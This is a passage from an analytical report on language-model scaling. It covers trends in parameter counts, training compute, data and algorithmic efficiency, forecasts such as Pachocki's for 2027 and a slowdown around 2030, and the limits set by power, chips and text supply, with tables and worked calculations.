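|---|---|---|---|---|
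| GPT-3, May 2020 | 15.9 times | +57% | 0.6 times | −8% |
| Switch-C, January 2021 | 1.8 times | +11% | 69 times | +116% |
| M6-10T, October 2021 | 0.28 times | −24% | – | – |
| PaLM, April 2022 | 5.1 times | +47% | 0.19 times | −32% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 4.1 times | +149% | 2.8 times | +94% |

Total parameter counts grew five times as fast when measured from GPT-3 as when measured from Switch-C, which came out less than eight months later. Neither rate describes a steady trend, because the largest total rose ninefold between those two models and then, apart from demonstrations such as M6-10T, stayed below about 2 trillion for five years. Chinese developers passed that level in 2026.

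The analyst firm Omdia published a lower figure in April 2026. According to its announcement, reproduced in BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by around 5% a year since 2021, after increasing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. The announcement does not list the models or explain the calculation.

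The figures are plausible if Omdia counted total parameters and included sparse models. Google's largest T5 model of 2019 had 11 billion parameters, so Switch-C was 143 times as large. Growth of 5% a year from Switch-C would lead to about 2 trillion parameters by spring 2026, roughly the size of Llama 4 Behemoth. The same growth from a model the size of GPT-3 would lead to only about 230 billion, far fewer than Kimi K2 had. Omdia's report came out before Kimi K3, which raised the rate.

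The slowdown began in 2021, well before agents were common, so DeepMind's Chinchilla results and the cost of serving many users explain its early years better than agents do. Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell linked the slowdown to agents, which do some of their work with software tools running on ordinary processors, and this may apply to recent models.

All these rates depend on published sizes, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. The United Nations University observes that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while independent estimates of training compute have kept rising. The closed models may be much larger. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's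 Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory of the chips it might run on. If so, the largest total parameter count would have roughly doubled every year since GPT-3.

### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% range is four- to sixfold a year.

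Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* explains the method, using data up to May 2024. The researchers kept only the language models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time, so the slope gives the yearly growth. Two lines that met around mid-2020 fitted better than one. Growth was faster before then, probably because language models were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Afterwards, compute grew 5.0-fold a year, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 7.3. The current estimate follows the top five models instead of the top ten.

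As a check, the researchers projected forward from GPT-3's training compute, assuming it grew four- or fivefold a year. This gave 1 to 3 × 10^25 operations for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 to 8 × 10^25 for December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for those two models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Both models were in the data that produced the growth rates, so the check is not a true forecast. Using only data from before GPT-3, the researchers would have estimated growth of three- to sevenfold a year.

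Epoch AI also estimated how much each cause contributed to the growth since 2018. The ranges in the next table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the shares come from comparing the logarithms of the three rates.

| Cause | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
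| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly over this period, because some models lack data on one or more of the causes. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Among the top five models, the number of chips accounted for even more of the growth, about 48%.

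Spending data imply a similar growth rate for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year.

### Why the trend does not lead to 3 × 10^27

According to Epoch AI, the trend in training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is less than the roughly 3 × 10^27 that a 10,000-fold increase from GPT-3 would give. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26.

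This is partly because GPT-3 was far above the trend. In Epoch AI's dataset, the five largest language-model training runs before GPT-3 used between 1.6 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 operations, with a geometric mean of about 3 × 10^22, a tenth of GPT-3's total. Multiplying that mean by 10,000 gives about 3 × 10^26, close to Grok 4's total. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year.

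Anthropic's models are still well below the trend. If a model took 10^26 operations in late 2026, training compute would have grown only 2.4-fold a year since GPT-3. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, which follows the models with the most training compute, whether or not they are the most capable. Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

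However, if outsiders have overestimated the training compute of other closed models, as Kaplan says they did for Claude, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent growth rate is too high.

Companies can use a lot of compute overall even when their training runs are smaller, because they also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

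### Growth in training text

Epoch AI estimates that the datasets for language models grow 3.7-fold a year, based on models going back to 2010. Our World in Data (2026) explains that these figures count each distinct piece of data once, however often a model sees it. They can therefore differ greatly from the number of training tokens. For example, Epoch AI lists a dataset size of one trillion for Yuan 1.0, but Inspur trained it on only 180 billion tokens.

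The leading models' token counts have grown more slowly than 3.7-fold a year. DeepSeek used 110 times as many tokens for V4-Pro as OpenAI did for GPT-3, or 2.2-fold growth a year. Growth of 3.7-fold a year would have brought V4-Pro to more than 600 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. Growth may also have slowed recently, since Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which came out a year before V4-Pro.

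Even so, most of the growth in compute since 2022 has come from training on more text. The next table gives active parameters, training tokens and compute as multiples of GPT-3's.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 3.1 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 (reported figures) | 1.6 | 43 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.3 | 52 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.28 | 110 | 31 |

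Google increased parameter count and training text by similar factors to build PaLM. For the later models, almost all the additional compute went into training on more text, and V4-Pro uses far fewer parameters per token than GPT-3.

### Algorithmic progress

Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same result. Researchers have measured this in several ways, with quite different answers.

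In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They modified the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more as methods improve:

effective parameters = N × e^(g × years)

Here g is the yearly rate of improvement, and training tokens have a similar formula with their own rate. The fit suggested that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, with a range of 2 to 22 months. Halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, compared with 64-fold for 2 months and 1.5-fold for 22 months.

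If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, the total saving would be about 22,000-fold. The researchers warned that they had not observed a gain that large in their data. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than better methods did.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by assuming that

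score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100% and a sets how steeply a benchmark's scores rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Test scores also reflect post-training, which the earlier study left out, so part of the difference may come from that.

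Experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year, then compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

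Their largest experiments used only 10^19 operations, about 1/31,000 of GPT-3's training compute, which may have hidden some of the gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations but 4-fold at 10^25. Moonshot's measurements at larger scale fall between the estimates. Kimi K3's design and data needed 2.5 times less compute than those of K2, released a year earlier.

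The share of progress that comes from algorithms depends on which rates one combines. The next table compares the logarithms of the rates, as the split of compute growth did above.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (Epoch AI's trend) | 2.8-fold | 39% |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 53% |
| 2.4-fold (a Claude model at 10^26 operations) | 6-fold | 67% |

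The last row is close to Kaplan's view that algorithms have dominated recent progress. It also falls within the guess of 60% to 80% in *My picture of the present in AI*. The figures from 2012 to 2023 support the opposite view, but developers' spending on compute was growing from a much lower base then, and most reasoning training came later.

### Why parameter count stopped tracking progress

In 2020, parameter count was a reasonable guide to training compute and ability because the main models were dense and developers trained them on similar amounts of text. Sparse models made parameter count a poor guide in 2021, and the Chinchilla results later led developers to vary the amount of text much more.

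Reasoning training then weakened the link between size and ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that they share a base model or have very similar ones. If so, OpenAI gained 22 points with little or no increase in model size. GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, scored 12 points below o3.

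Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to capability, which matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations as a threshold for frontier models. McCandlish said that this threshold alone would miss some highly capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be just below even that lower threshold, although the much older GPT-4 would be above it.

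## Forecasts of further scaling and what it is expected to bring

Since 2020, forecasters have tended to overestimate the size of future language models and underestimate their test scores. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times its estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. It is much less certain whether any company will pay for such a run, or what the resulting model could do. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in pretraining is possible as soon as 2027. Others expect growth to slow around 2030, or doubt that reinforcement learning can provide cheap progress for much longer.

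### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, based on his conversations with OpenAI. The number spread widely online, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected it before the launch. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, less than a fiftieth of Feldman's figure. Even a repeat of the roughly 117-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have given it only 20 trillion.

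The Chinchilla results made such a model look far more expensive. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters and 20 tokens for each would need 2 quadrillion tokens and

120 × (10^14)² = 1.2 × 10^30 operations,

or 2,400 times the estimate for Grok 4.

Gwern's 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis included a rough calculation of when a model might predict text as well as people do. If people's loss was half of GPT-3's, the fitted scaling law implied that matching them would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 21 doublings. The compute of the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months, a rate that would reach this level in 2027. Growth was much slower, and the largest known run used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, or about 11 doublings.

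Lukas Finnveden forecast test scores in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Finnveden took the results of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper and rescaled them so that guessing counted as 0 and the maximum as 1. GPT-3 scored 79.3% on the common-sense test HellaSwag when given examples, and guessing gives 25%, so its rescaled score is

(79.3 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 0.72.

Scores on most of the tests improved smoothly as the loss fell, but scores on arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI hardly improved until the largest models. Finnveden extrapolated the curves and concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and would more likely than not be reached by the time models used 100,000 to a million times as much compute as GPT-3.

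Training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, if the leaked figures are right. In OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 scores 95.3% on HellaSwag and 87.5% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. On Finnveden's scale, these scores are 0.94 and 0.75, up from 0.72 and 0.55 for GPT-3. On those figures, HellaSwag was nearly solved with less than a tenth of Finnveden's minimum compute estimate, but more than half of the gap between GPT-3's WinoGrande score and a perfect one remained.

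The forecast assumed the ratio of text to parameters that OpenAI recommended in 2020, so it understated how much performance later models would get from a given amount of compute. Finnveden (2023), in *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, updated the graphs and converted them to the Chinchilla formula, but GPT-4's scores were available for only a few of the tests, and developers have since stopped reporting results for many of them. The lower end of the forecast was roughly right or somewhat pessimistic, and the figure of a million times GPT-3's compute now looks far too high.

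Erdil's forecasts of December 2024 are harder to score because most of the models they concern have undisclosed sizes. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of his two examples, GPT-5 and Claude 4. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model, was presumably larger than GPT-4. Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, was slightly larger, while Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 were much smaller. The published sizes count against the forecast, but they leave out most of the models it was about.

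Erdil also gave a 60% chance that the largest frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years. That period ends in 2028, so the outcome is not yet known. The largest published size has so far risen about 1.4-fold, from Behemoth to Kimi K3. A tenfold increase from Behemoth would mean nearly 20 trillion parameters, twice the highest guess for Claude Mythos.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 without saying how much compute it used, so the forecast remains unresolved.

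### What a model of 100 trillion parameters would cost to run

Erdil estimated that a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to around 100 trillion parameters, could run on 2024 hardware at 10 to 20 tokens per second and about $3,000 per million output tokens. At 15 tokens per second, an hour of writing produces 54,000 tokens and costs

54,000 × $3,000 / 1,000,000 = $162.

That is close to the cost of hiring a skilled person. GPT-4.5 cost a twentieth as much per token, and many customers already found it too expensive.

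Erdil guessed that, on most customers' budgets, models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would outperform a much larger model by reasoning for longer, though he called this speculative. The largest Chinese models of 2026 are in that range. Chips now do the same arithmetic for less money, so the same model would cost less to run today.

### Four limits on training compute

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. For power, chips and data, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030 and estimated the largest training run it would allow. For latency, it calculated how much computation fits into a training run of limited length.

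| Constraint | Projected supply for one run | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

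Power is the tightest limit. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose training drew about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be about 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts.

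A developer would probably have to divide such a run among several sites.

Epoch AI's central estimate for chips was 100 million H100 equivalents, after setting aside chips for competing developers and for serving customers. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, these chips could perform 9 × 10^29 operations in about 260 days. Epoch AI thought the main bottlenecks would be advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and memory production.

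The data limit follows from the Chinchilla ratio. With D tokens and D/20 parameters, training compute is

6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²,

so 400 trillion tokens allow about 5 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI's totals include images, audio and video, and allow for repeated passes.

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, because each training step has to pass through all the layers in order and the next step cannot begin until the parameters have been updated. More chips allow more text per step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves the update. If a step takes at least one second and can usefully cover 100 million tokens, nine months of training can usefully cover at most 2.4 quadrillion tokens, however many chips the developer has.

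The largest known training run is now behind the pace that Epoch AI assumed. Training compute would have to grow 3.0-fold a year to get from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025 to 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. Starting from 10^26 operations in late 2026, which some Claude models may have used, it would have to grow 6.7-fold a year.

### Chips, sites and demand in 2026

The supply of AI computing power is growing quickly, but more slowly than training compute has. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Shipments sometimes jump, as in the third quarter of 2026, when Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power of the previous quarter. The computing capacity of the largest single data center has grown 3.3-fold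 a year since August 2024.

The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's total AI compute grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the total in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years.

Training also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. Epoch AI has estimated that AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. In May 2026 it found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chip sales overstate the gap, because newer systems get more out of each operation. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

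Construction time also constrains scaling. According to Epoch AI, xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical. Sites above a gigawatt often take longer, and Meta's Hyperion, which will exceed 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Companies therefore have to commit money to one generation of data centers before they know how well the previous generation's models will sell.

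PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and use 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still argues that all the main trends can continue until then. It lists a change in investors' mood, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for a slowdown. It also says that automating AI research could speed up growth.

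### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers could train on the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes poor-quality text and allows for several passes through the rest. They expected developers to run out of this text between 2026 and 2032.

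DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If the largest token counts keep growing 2.2-fold a year, they will reach that estimate in early 2029.

The compute a developer can use before running out of data depends on the number of tokens per parameter, r, because compute is 6 × D² / r. The next table compares the Chinchilla ratio, the ratio given by Tian and colleagues' formulas for a mixture-of-experts model, and the ratio Moonshot used for Kimi K2. For the sparse models, r is calculated using only active parameters.

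| Usable text | 20 tokens per parameter | 63 tokens per parameter | 475 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^27 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^28 | 8.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^29 | 9.5 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

If the central estimate of the stock is right, there is not enough text to support a run of 2 × 10^29 operations on text alone at any of these ratios. Developers would have to add images, video or synthetic text, or use more active parameters for each token of text. A shortage of text would therefore favour larger models, the opposite of the pressure that made models smaller after GPT-4.

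Better selection can also make a given stock go further, as Patel and Han's small-scale experiments suggest.

### From compute to abilities

Forecasters usually predict abilities from compute in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict the loss for a given amount of compute, then convert that loss into a test score using an S-shaped curve fitted to earlier models. The first step has a good record. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but only for a selected subset of the problems.

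When accuracy is forecast in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy, the errors add up. Formulas that go straight from compute to accuracy have sometimes extrapolated better in experiments with small models. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from loss, because loss depends on the probability of the correct token, while the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. A model that assigns the right answer a 40% probability gets the question right if the three other answers have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 45%.

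The relation between loss and score also changes when developers train models differently, as they did between GPT-4o and o1. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's point that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. A curve fitted to models that predate reasoning training would have badly underestimated the scores of o1 and o3.

A more ambitious method tries to avoid tests altogether. It asks how much text an ideal judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If the model's loss is 0.05 above the lowest possible level, the judge needs about

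ln(100) / 0.05 ≈ 92 tokens

to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the excess falls to 0.005, the judge needs about 920. Forecasters can then ask how much compute would make a model indistinguishable from a person over a text as long as a research paper. The method gives only a loose upper estimate. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and a model may do useful research long before it can imitate a researcher perfectly.

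Forecasts of further scaling are weakest where they use test scores to predict how well models will do useful work, a step no scaling law covers. An exam has short questions with known answers, while a job may require weeks of connected decisions.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Forecasting would be harder still if abilities appeared without warning. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al.) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Its examples include arithmetic in the GPT-3 family and a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On that test, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, but PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, scored above chance.

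Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% |
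| 0.65 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 77% |

The arithmetic of GPT-3 models seemed to improve suddenly with scale when only perfect answers counted, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it improved smoothly when they counted wrong digits instead. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They produced artificial jumps in the performance of image models by choosing a similar scoring method.

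This explains many of the jumps, but a model's usefulness can still rise suddenly while its underlying skill improves gradually, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. Giving partial credit helps forecasters only if someone has already thought of the task and tested smaller models on it.

Later work suggests that some jumps in ability are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu followed models of several sizes through training. On some tests, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, models of every size stayed near chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, then improved. The thresholds remained under scoring methods that give partial credit. The 2.2 figure applies only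 to their text and tokenizer.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) offers a partial remedy. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the jump in performance appear in weaker models, and the size of this shift helps predict where the jump will occur without fine-tuning. In the best cases, this method predicted an ability that would appear with up to four times as much compute. At the recent rate of growth, that is less than a year's warning, and the method again requires knowing which task to test.

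### Pachocki's expectations for 2027

虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not say which abilities. He also thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027.

The best argument for this is the sudden run of mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76, after OpenAI had been trying its models on open problems for more than a year. Pretraining research may change in the same way, because a researcher can measure a new method by the loss it achieves. Better methods would lower the loss of the next model, which could then find still better methods.

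There are signs that this has begun. According to 虎嗅网, in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some researchers credited discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent, for important ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining.

But a mathematical proof needs no experiments, and a computer can check it. A pretraining method has to be tested in a large model, because one that works in a small model may fail at scale, and that test takes weeks and many chips. Success at tasks that take a few hours is also weak evidence that a model could direct a research programme. The mathematical results are a single precedent, and nobody had predicted them from the loss.

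The date at which OpenAI reaches the range is easier to estimate. Cotra and Denain's fitted line has the loss falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026. From 0.76, it would take

(0.76 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.4 years

to reach the top of the range and about half a year to reach the bottom. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take roughly three to four years.

The compute needed to reduce the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 depends on the lowest possible loss, which is unknown. With unchanged methods, the reduction takes about six times the compute under the corrected Chinchilla formula if the lowest possible loss is 0.50, and nearly 300 times if it is 0.65. If it is 0.70, no model can reach 0.69.

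### A slowdown around 2030

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post by Nesov, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. It estimates that models trained in 2028 to 2030 on systems of about 2 gigawatts might still use 900 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or 2 × 10^28 operations. After that, spending could keep multiplying only if at least one AI company earned roughly a trillion dollars a year.

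Epoch AI's growth rates lead to the same conclusion. If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, or 1.49-fold a year instead of about fivefold. In that case,

log(5) / log(1.49) ≈ 4.0,

so each tenfold increase in compute would take four times as long. By Nesov's reckoning, an amount of scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT's launch would then take 20 to 25. Natural text would run out at about the same time. If reasoning training mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has, important abilities that are still missing by 2030 might then take decades.

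Revenue is the main uncertainty. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that had passed. If revenue kept growing that fast, it could reach a trillion dollars before the expected slowdown.

Spending is rising nearly as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $40 billion, and that this spending is quadrupling each year. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $640 billion a year, and three to $2.6 trillion. Spending can keep growing at this rate to 2028 only if revenue does too.

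If compute grew more slowly, language models would still improve because methods would keep getting better. But finding better methods depends partly on experiments that need compute, so methods would probably improve more slowly too, unless AI systems did much more of the research.

### Reinforcement learning and its cost

Epoch AI found that the highest score on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It also fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Apparently because of reasoning models, progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the index, the length of task that models can complete, and a set of mathematics tests.

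Toby Ord argues that this pace will be hard to keep up. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he cites the charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model reason with a hundred times as much compute raised its score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Scores rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning, so it would need a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning compute.

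Ord then compares this with pretraining. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in reasoning compute. Matching it with reinforcement learning would take

1,000² = 1,000,000 times

as much reinforcement learning.

The charts can make such gains appear to need less compute than they do. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also by Ord, explains that the charts' horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size takes many times more compute than the last.

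The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it started so small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% of the pretraining compute. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5. Epoch AI made a similar point in 2025, when it estimated that reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year.

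Ord's figures come from one early reasoning model and one mathematics test, which weakens the argument. Developers have since improved their methods and built many more training tasks. Ivanov found that open models gained 6.9 index points a year at a fixed pretraining loss, which shows that training after pretraining kept adding a lot until July 2026. The finding doesn't show how much extra compute the gain took, so it is compatible with Ord's view that each further step takes far more compute than the last.

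Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are more optimistic about what later training can do. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently, which could then build still better systems. If so, reinforcement learning might need to keep working only a little longer before its costs stop being the main limit.

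### Evidence that would decide between the expectations

OpenAI's loss figures will test Pachocki's forecast within months. A fall to 0.70 by the middle of 2027 would mean the fast trend had continued, while a loss still above 0.74 would suggest the company had mostly been catching up in 2026. The claim about new abilities needs a stricter test, in which OpenAI names the abilities, or at least the tasks, before training the model. Otherwise almost any new achievement could count as a success.

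Raschka's proposed chart of loss against training compute would show whether better methods or larger training runs caused the recent fall in loss. If loss falls at a constant level of compute, and falls faster as AI agents do more of the research, that would be the best evidence that self-accelerating AI progress is approaching. If loss falls only when compute rises, limits on chips, power and money directly restrict how far it can fall.

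A developer could test Ord's argument by training copies of one base model with 1, 10 and 100 units of reinforcement learning and publishing their scores on a wide range of long tasks. The rate at which scores rise with training would show whether reinforcement learning has become more efficient since o1. Scores for released models cannot show this, because the base model, the training tasks and the amount of reasoning usually change together.

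Signs of a slowdown will appear before the slowdown itself, because large sites take years to build and the contracts companies sign in 2027 and 2028 will largely determine how much compute is available in 2030. If AI revenue is still growing severalfold each year by then, the trillion-dollar condition may be met. If orders for chips and power level off first, training compute will probably level off too.
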